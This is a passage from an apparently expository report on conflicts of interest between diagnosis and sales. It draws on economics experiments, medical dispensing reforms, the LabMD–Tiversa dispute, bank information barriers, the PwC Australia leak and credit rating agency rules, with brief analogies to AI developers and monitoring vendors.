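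The experiment had 16 versions, with and without liability, verifiability, competition and the chance for sellers to build a reputation. The table covers the four versions without competition or reputation. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| Rules | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
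| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

In theory, liability and verifiability should have worked equally well, but verifiability had almost no effect. Liability worked, although buyers paid more for the product. Without liability, buyers earned about 1 per round on average, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

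Overtreatment was rare in all four versions, at no more than 6%. Sellers most often charged 6 for the cheap product and 8 for the expensive one, which gave them margins of 4 and 2, so they earned more by supplying too little. The experiment supports the claim that sellers respond to margins, but it doesn't show that they generally oversell. Whether a security company would oversell depends on which of its products has the higher margin, and outsiders rarely know which one does.

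Equal margins did not reliably make sellers honest either. Sellers chose equal margins only about 4% of the time, and when they did, they still oversold in 40% of cases where buyers could verify which product they had received. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers disliked earning less than the buyer and supplied the wrong product out of resentment, since this cost them nothing.

Reputation helped a little. Without other safeguards, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but it did not reduce undertreatment. But buyers could remember only their own experience with a seller, so public reviews might have had a stronger effect. Competition lowered prices by about two units without making sellers more honest overall.

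Even with no safeguards, 27% of sellers supplied the right product in every round. The argument therefore describes an incentive that many sellers will not act on. The stakes were also small, with average earnings of 14 euros, and sellers always knew what the buyer needed. In real markets a diagnosis can be wrong, and Dulleck and colleagues note that this gives a seller who can be sued for doing too little a reason to do too much.

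In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested real businesses. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), they sent customers with identical scripts to 61 Austrian computer repair shops. Every computer had the same planted fault, a bad memory module, and half the customers said insurance would cover the bill.

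The University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers* reports that repairs cost 80% more for insured customers. Kerschbamer and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from unnecessary parts and charges for time the shops had not worked. In a survey, repair shops said insured customers were less likely to worry about the cost.

Because the fault was identical, the customers' needs can't explain the difference in price. The result shows that some repairers charge more when they expect customers to object less, and a company whose insurer pays for recovery after a cyberattack may also object less. But every shop both diagnosed and repaired the computers, so the experiment can't show whether separating the two jobs would have lowered the bills.

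### Reforms that stopped doctors from selling drugs

Medicine offers a more direct test of separation, because some countries have stopped doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. *Antimicrobial Resistance Determinants and Future Control* reports that doctors in many Asian countries traditionally made up for low fees by prescribing large amounts of antibiotics. In South Korea, drugs once brought in more than 40% of revenue at many clinics, according to *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics*.

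South Korea banned physicians from dispensing drugs in 2000. *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing* summarises a 2005 study by Sylvia Park, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues that compared prescriptions before and after the ban. Among patients with viral illnesses, which antibiotics do not cure, the share who received antibiotics fell from 80.8% to 72.8%. Among patients with bacterial illnesses, it fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%.

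The reduction was largest where the drugs were least useful, which is good evidence that the profit had influenced prescriptions. After separation, nearly three quarters of patients with viral illnesses still received antibiotics, even though their doctors no longer earned anything by selling them. Habit and patients' expectations may explain part of this.

Antibiotic prescriptions continued to fall for years. *Antibiotic control policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* reports that the share of patients with acute upper respiratory infections who received antibiotics in primary care fell from 72.9% in 2002 to 42.7% in 2013. By then the government was also reviewing doctors' antibiotic use and publishing the results, so the fall can't be attributed to separation alone.

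Doctors went on strike over the reform, and the government raised their fees by as much as 44% to settle the dispute. A company that separates diagnosis from sales may likewise face demands for higher pay from staff who lose commissions, or may have to charge more for the diagnosis that sales used to subsidise.

In 1997, Taiwan began a weaker reform that let clinics keep dispensing drugs if they employed a pharmacist. Chou, Yip and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of separating drug prescribing and dispensing on provider behaviour*, noted that such policies were popular in Asian debates but that there was little evidence on their effects.

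Taiwan's later experience shows how sellers can get around a separation. Some clinics set up their own "gateway" pharmacies, which were formally separate but sent the profits back to the doctors. *Adverse pharmaceutical payment incentives and providers behaviour* found that a 2002 change in payment rules significantly increased these pharmacies' market share and reduced the earnings of clinics that did not own one. A security company could do the same by moving its threat research to a subsidiary and keeping the profits in one group.

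In the canton of Zurich, some doctors sell drugs and others don't, so researchers can compare them without relying on a reform. *Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland* reported results consistent with the prediction that doctors who sell drugs prescribe more of them. These doctors' patients also used more generic drugs, which are cheaper for patients but can bring doctors a higher margin under Swiss price rules. The margin may therefore push the seller towards a product that is good for the buyer. However, the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the insurance data did not record.

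Dulleck and colleagues cite a 2007 study of coronary artery disease by Christopher Afendulis and Daniel Kessler, which found that combining diagnosis and treatment raised costs but improved health under some conditions.

### LabMD and Tiversa

A dispute between two American companies shows how these problems can arise in security. LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. Tiversa, a security company in Pennsylvania, searched file-sharing networks for leaked documents and sold help to the organisations that had leaked them. In 2008 Tiversa found a LabMD billing file with personal data on about 9,300 people. It told LabMD and offered its services, but LabMD refused.

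Tiversa later arranged for the file to reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2013 the FTC accused LabMD of failing to protect patients' data. LabMD alleged that Tiversa had exaggerated the leak to win its business, then reported it to the FTC in retaliation when LabMD refused.

A former Tiversa employee supported much of this in 2015, when he testified with immunity from prosecution. He said he had found the file only on LabMD's own computer, and that Tiversa's chief executive had directed him to fabricate evidence that it had spread to others. He also testified that Tiversa gave the FTC the names of companies that had declined Tiversa's services. The chief executive denied wrongdoing.

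The FTC's administrative judge believed the former employee and gave no weight to Tiversa's evidence that the file had spread. He dismissed the case in November 2015 because the agency's lawyers had not shown that LabMD's practices had harmed consumers or were likely to. In 2016 the FTC's commissioners reversed his decision. They held that exposing the medical data was itself a harm and did not rely on the disputed evidence.

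In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the FTC commissioners' order because it required LabMD to run a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing. The court only assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's security had been unlawfully poor. None of these rulings decided whether Tiversa had committed fraud or extortion, since it was not a defendant in the FTC's case.

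The leak was real. LabMD could look for the file on its own computers, but it could not easily check the more frightening claim that the file had spread, because Tiversa had the search system and the records. If the former employee's account is right, the seller exaggerated the part of the diagnosis that the buyer was least able to check. In 2008, an independent company with access to the raw search records might have settled whether the file had spread.

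In the economists' model, a customer who rejects the advice can leave. The alleged retaliation goes beyond that model, because a security company that knows about a customer's weakness can harm the customer by revealing it. But reporting a leak of medical data to a regulator can be a public service, so the same report might be responsible disclosure or punishment for a refused sale, depending on the motive.

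The conflict of interest in selling both diagnosis and remedy is different from outright crime. In December 2025 two American security professionals, an incident-response manager and a ransomware negotiator, pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Prosecutors said one victim paid about $1.2 million in the 2023 attacks. The two men's regular jobs were to help companies recover from such attacks. Separating diagnosis from remedy would have done little to stop them, because they caused the damage themselves and did not need anyone to trust their advice.

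## Information barriers in banks and advisory firms

Investment banks have dealt with conflicts between research and sales for decades, mostly by keeping both in one company and limiting what passes between them. A large bank advises companies on mergers and share offerings, trades shares, and employs research analysts who publish advice on which shares to buy. It needs barriers between these businesses to prevent leaks of confidential information and pressure on the analysts.

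Leaks are a danger because bankers may know about a merger weeks before the public does. A colleague on the trading desk who heard about it could buy the target's shares early and profit at other investors' expense. Bankers also have a reason to pressure analysts for favourable coverage, since they earn fees from the companies the analysts write about.

A barrier against leaks does little to prevent pressure, because a banker can ask an analyst to raise a client's rating without revealing any secret. An analyst whose pay is safe from the bankers can still overhear them discussing a merger, so a barrier against pressure does equally little to prevent leaks.

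| | Barrier against leaks | Barrier against pressure |
|---|---|---|
| What it blocks | Unpublished facts that could move a share price | Requests, threats and rewards |
| Whom it protects | Other investors and the client with the secret | Readers of the research |
| Main controls | Restricted access, lists of sensitive shares, records of who knows what | Limits on who can review research, supervise analysts or set their pay |
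| Typical sign of failure | A well-timed trade | Ratings that consistently favour clients |
| Main US rule | Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act | FINRA Rule 2241 |

AI companies have both problems. A product team could press researchers for alarming findings, and it could learn of a software flaw before the software's maker has fixed it.

### How banks try to stop leaks

The govinfo text of Section 15(g) requires every registered broker or dealer to write, maintain and enforce procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of material, non-public information. Information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A firm can break the law by failing to enforce its procedures, even if nobody trades on the information.

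Congress imposed the duty in 1988 and left most of the details to others. In 1990, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the minimum elements of an adequate barrier. NASD, a self-regulatory body for US brokers, and the New York Stock Exchange then described these elements in more detail (NASD 1991).

Suppose a bank is advising one company on a secret plan to buy another. It keeps the deal files on a system that other departments cannot access, and its traders and sales staff work in a different part of the building. Within the banking department, only people who need the information for their work receive it.

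The bankers also tell the control room about the plan. The control room is a group in the compliance department that can see both sides of the barrier. It decides whether the plan is material and, if so, puts the target company on a watch list. Few people see this list, and the rest of the bank goes on trading the target's shares as usual. Compliance staff check those trades, including employees' personal ones, for anything odd, such as a large purchase by someone who rarely trades. NASD warned firms not to skip an investigation just because the employee worked in a "non-sensitive" department.

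Unlike a watch list, a restricted list circulates among the bank's staff, and the bank limits or forbids trading in the shares on it. The bank may also forbid staff from recommending them. This gives stronger protection than a watch list, but traders who see a company added may guess that a deal is coming. A bank can therefore keep a company on the watch list while a deal is secret and move it to the restricted list once the deal is public. For both lists, the bank has to record when it added and removed each company and name someone who can explain why.

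Sometimes the bankers need help from an analyst who knows the target's industry. If a general question would not reveal the plan, they can ask it without explaining why. Otherwise the analyst needs a wall-crossing. The bank promptly tells the compliance or legal department and records the analyst's name and department, the date, the company concerned and the person who asked for the crossing. From then on, compliance treats the analyst as a temporary member of the banking department. If someone later trades suspiciously, investigators can use the log to see who had the information, though the log can't prevent the analyst from misusing it.

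Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a bank needs restricted lists as well as a wall. Leonard Chazen argued that a wall was enough. Lipton and Mazur, in *The Chinese Wall*, replied that a wall alone would not meet the expectations of an average investor and that courts might not accept it as a defence. They wanted restricted lists to reinforce it. A customer whose broker recommends a share would be surprised to learn that the broker's colleagues knew the company was in trouble. The wall keeps the broker from knowing this, but the customer still loses money. A restricted list at least stops the broker from making the recommendation.

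### What inspectors found in 2012

An SEC staff report (2012) describes how brokerage firms handle confidential information, based on inspections of 19 firms, including six of the largest. By then, firms had been required to have a barrier for more than 20 years. *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012), a law firm's summary of the report, lists weaknesses at nearly every step.

Control rooms often learned of deals late. Some firms added a company to a list only after a client had formally hired them, although their bankers could have had inside information well before that. No firm had a way to detect confidentiality agreements that staff made by email or word of mouth without telling the control room. Staff with inside information also met sales and trading staff informally and kept no record of the meetings.

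Firms classed some senior executives as "above the wall", which let them receive secrets from the bankers while managing the businesses that sold and traded shares. The inspectors also found that some of these executives faced no monitoring or restrictions. A bank or an AI developer needs someone to run the whole company, but it can still log what its executives learn and review the decisions they make afterwards.

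The inspectors also criticised firms that let people cross the wall but never reviewed the trading that followed. A log of crossings is of little use if nobody compares it with later trades. These findings concern weak controls and don't show how many people traded on what they learned.

Breaking the rules can be expensive even without a charge of insider trading. CCBJ, a journal for corporate lawyers, reported that Janney Montgomery Scott, a brokerage, paid $850,000 to settle charges under Section 15(g). Janney's procedures required a compliance officer to sit in on meetings between bankers and analysts to make sure that nothing improper passed between them. The SEC found that the firm had let other staff do the job. Janney neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to hire a compliance consultant.

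### How banks try to keep pressure off analysts

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Its *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* contains the main US rules against pressure on analysts. Investment bankers may not read a report before publication, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Senior managers from outside investment banking set the research budget. Analysts may not help to win banking business, and nobody may retaliate against them for an unfavourable report. The company under review may see a draft only to check the facts.

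A committee that includes no bankers must approve each lead analyst's pay at least once a year and record its reasons. It considers the quality of the research and how well the recommended shares performed, which gives analysts some reward for being right. It also considers ratings from clients and the sales force, so analysts still have a reason to please the people who earn commissions when customers trade.

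The rules on pay are also limited. A firm may not pay an analyst for a particular banking deal or for contributing to the banking business. But it must disclose when an analyst's pay depends partly on the firm's investment banking revenue, which implies that such pay is sometimes allowed. An analyst paid this way earns slightly more when that revenue rises.

FINRA also requires firms to publish figures that let readers check for bias themselves. Each report with a rating must show what share of the firm's ratings are "buy", "hold" and "sell", and what percentage of the companies in each group were recent banking clients. If clients made up 40% of the "buy" group and 5% of the "sell" group, a reader would have reason to suspect bias. The figures can't prove it, because the clients might be better companies, but they are easy to produce and don't depend on anyone's account of their motives.

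The UK has separate rules for the two purposes as well. The Financial Conduct Authority's handbook lets a firm with a Chinese wall withhold information held in one part of its business from customers of another. If the wall works, the regulator does not treat staff on one side as knowing what colleagues on the other side know. Other rules cover analysts' independence and call for physical separation from colleagues with conflicting interests, or another barrier where physical separation would be disproportionate. Credit rating agencies must likewise keep their rating analysts apart from sales.

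### The 2003 research settlement

The US rules against pressure on analysts grew out of a scandal over internet companies. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released internal emails from the investment bank Merrill Lynch. In one, a colleague of Merrill's internet analyst, Henry Blodget, wrote that "the whole idea that we are independent from banking is a big lie". When an investor asked Blodget what was interesting about the company GoTo.com apart from the banking fees, he answered "nothin". He also privately called another company, InfoSpace, a "piece of junk" while Merrill recommended its shares to the public.

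These emails show commercial pressure on the analysts rather than leaks of confidential information. The analysts had low opinions of the companies but published something else because the bank wanted the companies' business. They could have formed those opinions from public information, so even a perfect watch list would have changed nothing.

The Global Research Analyst Settlement followed in April 2003. Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* dates the alleged misconduct to about mid-1999 through mid-2001. Ten of the largest banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, and two more joined in 2004. Of the original sum, $432.5 million was for independent firms' research, which the banks had to offer their customers for five years, and $80 million was for investor education. Blodget paid $4 million and Jack Grubman, a telecommunications analyst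 at Salomon Smith Barney, paid $15 million. Both accepted lifetime bans from the industry. The banks and the two analysts neither admitted nor denied the charges.

The banks also promised to separate research from banking physically and to give research its own managers and compliance staff. Analysts' pay could not depend on banking results, except through the results of the whole firm. Analysts could no longer join sales pitches, and someone from compliance or legal had to be present for most of their conversations with bankers.

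Chaperoning is strict because it does not rely on either side to notice or report pressure. It is also expensive and discourages harmless conversations along with harmful ones. In 2010 the federal court supervising the settlement relaxed several terms but refused to let bankers and analysts talk more freely without a chaperone.

### Whether the settlement still binds the banks

The promises no longer bind the banks. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the banks asked the court in June and December 2025 to end what remained of them, and the SEC consented on 5 December. The settlement had always allowed later rules to replace its terms, and the SEC considered that Rule 2241, from 2015, had done so. The change still needed the court's approval when some law firms began treating the matter as finished, including Freshfields, whose *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst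 Settlement* (2025) called it "the end of an era". The court has since approved the change, as FINRA's chief executive Robert Cook notes in *Time to Move On*.

The remaining rules give each firm more discretion. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) reports the banks' argument that Rule 2241 permits harmless contact if the firm manages the conflict effectively. A firm may still use chaperones but can choose other safeguards.

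Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again. He cited an analyst who had improperly helped a bank compete for a share offering. Cook replied that the analyst's bank had never been part of the settlement, and that FINRA had punished the bank under FINRA's own rules. He added that FINRA had also punished several settlement banks over the same offering, so the stricter terms had not prevented misconduct at those banks.

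Cook is right that the settlement did not stop every violation, but one case can't show how many others the settlement prevented. He was also defending his own organisation's rules. His best argument is that the settlement applied only to the few original banks that still existed, while FINRA's rules also apply to more than 250 other firms.

FINRA may loosen those research rules too. In its October 2026 agenda, FINRA listed a plan to "streamline" them as far as the statutes allow, but it had not yet published a proposal.

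### Whether analysts became less biased

Economists usually measure this kind of bias by comparing analysts whose bank does business with a company to analysts at other banks who cover the same company. If the company's bankers have no influence, the two groups should give similar ratings on average. Before a European directive on market abuse took effect, "sell" and "strong sell" ratings made up 18% of recommendations from brokers without a recent banking tie to the company, but only 7% of those from brokers with one.

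In the United States, the gap narrowed after 2003 but did not close. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that a banking tie no longer made analysts more likely to issue an optimistic rating, but still made them reluctant to issue a pessimistic one. The new rules may have stopped banks from demanding favourable ratings without making analysts comfortable criticising clients.

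The ratings also became less useful overall. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative to investors, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative, which outweighed the gain. Many firms had also replaced a five-step scale with a three-step one, so part of the change may come from the new scale rather than from more honest opinions. A barrier can remove a bias without giving analysts the time, money or skill to produce better research.

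These changes are hard to attribute to the barrier alone. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) point out that US regulators changed several rules at once, including those on the content of reports, analysts' pay and what companies could tell analysts privately. The internet boom had also ended, so analysts had less reason for optimism and banks had fewer share offerings to sell.

One way around the problem is to compare banks that faced different rules. The self-regulators' new rules applied to all brokerage firms, while the settlement applied only to the big ones (Madureira, 2004, *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*). Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017, *Journal of Financial Economics*) used this difference and found that bias towards banking clients fell substantially at the banks in the settlement. At the others, they found strong evidence of bias both before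 and after 2003.

This is the best evidence that general rules were not enough, and it weakens the case for relying on them now. But the settlement banks had also paid large fines and had their emails published in newspapers, and either could have made them more careful. FINRA has since rewritten the general rules, so the bias that persisted after 2003 may be smaller today.

Agrawal and Chen (2008) found in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* that conflicts of interest made analysts more optimistic, especially during the boom, but that share prices and trading volumes reacted as if investors had allowed for this. Recommendations from more conflicted analysts did not perform worse over the following year. Market prices mostly reflect large investors, though, and private savers might still have believed the ratings. Investors could also compare many analysts with one another and with the company's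 accounts, whereas few such comparisons exist for an unreleased AI model.

### Whether information stays behind the barrier

Insider trading is hard to observe directly, so researchers look for trading patterns that suggest access to private information. In a 2008 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman compared bank loans with the investments of mutual funds in the same financial groups. After a bank lent to a company, the affiliated funds tended to increase their holdings in it, and these investments did unusually well. They concluded that private information was passing from the lenders to the funds despite the formal separation.

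This pattern is suspicious but doesn't show whether or how confidential information passed. A loan is often public news, and fund managers may know their own bank's lending standards well enough to interpret the news better than outsiders. If confidential information did pass, it could have been in a casual conversation, which restricting access to files would not prevent.

Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues (2011), in *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research*, studied analysts whose bank had lent money to the companies they covered. These analysts forecast profits more accurately than other analysts, but only after the loan began. Their recommendations and long-term growth forecasts were too optimistic both before and after the loan began.

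The improvement after the loan suggests that the analysts learned something from the lending side. If so, better information did not make their recommendations more honest, which fits the distinction between leaks and pressure. The analysts seem to have been most accurate on near-term profits, which could be checked against the company's next accounts. They were more generous on questions that would take years to settle.

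### PwC Australia

PwC Australia, one of the country's four largest accounting and consulting firms, sold companies advice on how to pay less tax. At the same time, Peter Collins, a partner and the firm's head of international tax, was helping the Australian Treasury design laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He signed confidentiality agreements with the Treasury, then repeatedly passed what he learned to colleagues.

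Emails that the Australian Senate published in May 2023 show that PwC staff used the information to prepare ways around a new anti-avoidance law, and offered them to large American companies before the law took effect in January 2016. In one email, a colleague of Collins said his information had helped to win the work, which had brought in about A$2.5 million.

This was a leak, although nobody traded shares. The government consulted Collins because he understood how companies avoid tax, and his firm earned money from the same expertise. Apollo Research is in a similar position when it tests other companies' monitoring systems while selling its own.

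The most basic failure was that Collins advised both the Treasury and PwC's clients. A barrier can keep information from passing between two people, but it can't stop one person from using in one role what he learned in the other. The bank inspectors in 2012 had also warned about staff with two jobs. PwC could have barred Collins from selling advice on the new laws until they were public, or sent the Treasury a partner who did not sell such advice. Either choice would have had a drawback, since the partner most useful to the Treasury was also among the most useful to clients.

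The confidentiality agreements bound Collins but did little to control what his colleagues received. The Tax Practitioners Board, which registers Australian tax advisers, found that PwC had no adequate arrangements for managing the conflicts of interest the agreements created. In a bank, such an agreement should have gone to the control room, which could have listed the Treasury's plans as sensitive and logged everyone who received them. When the subject appeared in sales material, someone outside the tax practice would have had reason to ask where the information came from.

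Managers did not stop the information from spreading either. Recipients of the emails included Tom Seymour, who ran the firm's tax business and later became chief executive. He said he had not realised the material was confidential. Dozens of people saw some of the emails, yet the information kept circulating. An independent review for PwC by the businessman Ziggy Switkowski later described a culture that put revenue growth first and gave the chief executive too much power. Limits on what auditors may sell to their audit clients could not have helped much, because they protect the audit rather than a government's secrets.

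The Treasury relied on signed promises and could not see what happened inside PwC. The Australian Taxation Office noticed in 2016 that companies were responding to the new law suspiciously fast. But PwC withheld many documents by claiming legal privilege, and tax secrecy laws limited what the office could tell other agencies. The Tax Practitioners Board did not sanction anyone until late 2022, when it cancelled Collins's registration, barred him for two years and ordered PwC to improve its training and controls.

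The larger consequences came only after the emails became public. Seymour resigned as chief executive within days, PwC removed several other partners, and the Treasury referred the matter to the federal police. PwC sold its government consulting business to a private equity firm for A$1. In 2024 Australia raised the maximum penalty for promoting tax exploitation schemes from A$7.8 million to more than A$780 million.

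## Credit rating agencies and the separation of analysis from sales

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Like bank analysts, they face commercial pressure not to offend clients, but their client is usually the borrower being rated, who chooses the agency and pays for the rating itself. Since 2015, US rules have barred anyone who sells ratings from helping to decide them.

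### How a rating is commissioned, paid for and used

An issuer, meaning a company or bank that plans to sell bonds, usually approaches one or more agencies before the sale. An agency's analysts study the issuer's finances, apply the agency's published method and often give preliminary feedback. If the issuer goes ahead, a committee votes on the rating. The agency then publishes it and reviews it as conditions change. S&P's scale runs down from AAA through AA, A and BBB, with smaller steps called notches in between.

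Investors use ratings to compare bonds they don't have time to study. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so an issuer with a higher rating can borrow from more investors at a lower interest rate.

The agencies originally sold ratings to investors and began charging issuers in the early 1970s. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Under the issuer-pays model, everyone can see the rating for free, but the issuer can drop an agency whose rating it dislikes and promise future work to one it likes.

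This leverage was greatest in structured finance. A bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells several classes of bonds backed by the pool. The safest class gets paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even if many of the mortgages are weak. A few banks arranged many of these deals, so each was a valuable client. The Congressional Research Service (2021) cites press reporting that structured finance brought in 53% of the revenue of Moody's, one of the largest agencies, by early 2007.

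Charging investors instead would create other conflicts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) points out that subscribers may own bonds whose price depends on the rating, or may need a certain rating to comply with regulations. A fund that is allowed to buy only AAA bonds but wants a high return could prefer an agency that gives generous ratings.

### The US rules

The SEC registers credit rating agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". There were nine in 2021, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*, the three largest earned 91% of the revenue.

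SEC Rule 17g-5 lets an agency keep some conflicts of interest, including payment by issuers, if it discloses them and manages them under written procedures. The rule forbids other conflicts outright. An agency may not issue a rating for a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous year, and neither the agency nor the analysts on a rating may own securities of the company they rate.

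The 10% limit prevents an agency from depending on a single client, but the agency can still depend on one kind of client. For example, twelve banks could each provide 5% of its revenue without exceeding the limit. Together they would provide 60%, and they might all want lenient ratings of the same product.

In 2009 the SEC added a requirement that issuers of structured products share data with rating agencies they haven't hired. The law firm Chapman attributes the change partly to worries about ratings shopping, in which an issuer seeks several opinions and uses the most favourable. Whatever an issuer gives its hired agency, it must post at the same time on a password-protected website, so that other agencies can rate the product uninvited. An agency that uses this access for ten or more products in a year must rate at least 10% of them to keep it, which discourages agencies from collecting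 data without publishing ratings.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required the SEC to stop sales and marketing considerations from influencing ratings. The resulting amendment to Rule 17g-5 took effect in June 2015. It forbids an agency to issue a rating if anyone who helps determine the rating or develop its methodology also takes part in sales or is influenced by sales considerations.

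The act also changed how agencies govern themselves. Under the U.S. Code, at least half of an agency's directors must be independent, and some of those must be users of ratings. Independent directors serve one fixed term of at most five years and cannot be reappointed. The compliance officer may not produce ratings, work in sales or set pay for other departments, and the officer's own pay may not depend on the agency's financial results.

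Look-back reviews cover analysts who leave to work for a client. If an analyst helps to rate a bank's bonds in March and joins the bank in September, the agency must review whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating, and revise the rating if necessary. Agencies must also report many such moves to the SEC, which publishes the reports.

The SEC examines every agency at least once a year and publishes a summary of its findings. Examiners check how the agency manages conflicts of interest and whether it follows its own methods. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods themselves, so an agency could faithfully follow a poor method and pass. However, the SEC can suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate them with integrity. In deciding this, the SEC must consider whether the agency's ratings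 have been inaccurate over a sustained period.

### Ownership and rotation in the EU

The European Union regulates credit rating agencies under Regulation 1060/2009, which it tightened in 2013. Its rules are stricter than the American ones on who may own an agency and how long an agency or analyst may work for the same client.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts and sales | Nobody who helps to decide ratings may take part in sales | Analysts may not negotiate fees, and their pay may not depend on revenue from the companies they rate |
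| Owners of the agency | The ban on holdings in rated companies covers the agency and its analysts | An agency may not rate a company if one investor holds 10% or more of both |
| Owners of rival agencies | No specific limit | An investor with 5% of one agency generally may not hold 5% of another |
| Rotation of analysts | Not required | Lead analysts must leave a client after four years |
| Rotation of agencies | Not required | Four-year limit, only for bonds backed by other securitised bonds |
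| Structured products | Rival agencies can get the issuer's data | The issuer must hire at least two agencies |

The limits on ownership address pressure from large shareholders, who can influence the managers of both analysts and sales staff even when a barrier separates the two groups. The limit on owning rival agencies is meant to keep those agencies competing with each other.

Rotating analysts can weaken a friendship with a client, but the new analyst works for the same agency, which still wants the client's fees. Rotating agencies goes further, because an agency that must leave soon has less future income to protect. The issuer still chooses the next agency, though, so that agency has to win the contract. In 2011 the European Commission proposed rotating agencies for most issuers, but the final law applied this only to a small and complex part of the market.

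### S&P and the missing 0.10%

In November 2022 S&P Global Ratings agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had broken the rule on sales influence. The SEC's *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) recounts the case almost hour by hour. S&P neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In July 2017 an unnamed issuer hired S&P and several other agencies to rate bonds backed by "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. S&P had not rated such a deal for more than two years. Its commercial employees, who managed client relationships, called the job a "big win".

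To earn an AAA rating, the safest bonds needed a minimum cushion against losses. S&P's analysts told the issuer on 18 July that 0.60% would be enough, and the deal provided 0.65%. On 4 August, when the issuer was already selling the bonds, the analysts discovered that the correct minimum was 0.75%.

The issuer complained to the commercial employees and threatened to drop S&P from the deal and end the relationship in mortgage bonds. The employees emailed the analysts the same day to say that 92% of the offering was sold and that the issuer had to decide by the next day whether to continue without S&P.

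S&P's rules required a compliance official to check such emails first. The official removed a sentence about the "major ramifications" for S&P's business and reputation, but a second official later sent the analysts the full version. The same failure happened with another email five days later. Compliance staff also listened in on several calls between the two groups.

The issuer also pressed the analysts directly to consider whether a "trigger", a feature of the deal that governed the order of payments, could make up for the missing 0.10%. On Monday 7 August the analysts told the issuer that it could. They withdrew that answer on Tuesday after colleagues questioned whether S&P's criteria allowed it, and the issuer threatened to sue.

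The analysts worked through the night on different economic scenarios. They found that the trigger would provide enough protection if at least a modest downturn came within 15 years. S&P's economic outlook covered only the next three to five years, so the analysts studied past economic cycles and concluded that such a downturn was likely. On Wednesday, shortly before the issuer set the price, a committee unanimously approved the AAA rating.

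S&P's internal reviewers disagreed with this use of judgement but found that the analysts had not misapplied the criteria. A final committee, which included new members, heard both sides and approved the rating on 29 August.

The SEC considered that the number, urgency and timing of the messages had made the commercial employees participants in the rating decision. It did not find that the rating was wrong or that these employees had changed it, but an attempt to influence a rating is enough to break the rule. The SEC therefore did not have to prove what had persuaded the analysts, which would have been almost impossible because they had a technical argument for the result. However, it must show that a violation affected a rating before it can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for breaking the rule.

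S&P had itself reported the case to the SEC. Besides the fine, it accepted a censure and agreed to withdraw the ratings. It also moved from chaperoning towards a ban. Commercial employees may not discuss a new rating with analysts from the start of the analysis until publication, except in chaperoned conversations with certain senior analytical managers.

Enforcing a ban also requires records that investigators can check. In a separate order, the SEC found that S&P employees, including senior ones, had discussed ratings since at least 2020 in text and WhatsApp messages that the firm did not keep. That case was about record-keeping rather than sales pressure, but compliance staff can't check messages for sales pressure if the firm doesn't keep them.

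At a small agency, the same person may handle both analysis and sales. Five months before the S&P settlement, the SEC (2022) charged Egan-Jones and its founder, Sean Egan, who had headed the ratings group while involved in marketing to a client. Congress had allowed small agencies to be exempted from the separation requirement, but an exemption does not remove the founder's conflict of interest.

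S&P's new policy would have blocked the commercial employees' emails, but not the issuer's suggestion about the trigger or its threat to sue. The issuer also dropped S&P from the riskier bonds in the deal. An internal barrier that shields analysts from sales staff can't stop a client from taking its business to another agency.

### Ratings shopping

An issuer that can choose among agencies can raise its published rating without pressuring any of them. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond honestly, each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch, so about two thirds of ratings fall within a notch of the truth. The issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the highest.

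The published rating is too high unless all three agencies err on the low side, which happens one time in eight. To find the average inflation, let φ be the density of a standard normal error and Φ the probability that an error is below a given value. Any of the three errors can be the largest, and the other two must then be smaller:

E(largest error) = 3 ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)² dx

Integration by parts turns the right-hand side into 6 ∫ φ(x)² Φ(x) dx. Because φ² is symmetric around zero, we can replace Φ with its average of ½, which leaves 3 ∫ φ(x)² dx = 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 notches. No agency is corrupt, and the average of the three ratings would be unbiased.

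The inflation grows with the number of agencies and with how much they disagree:

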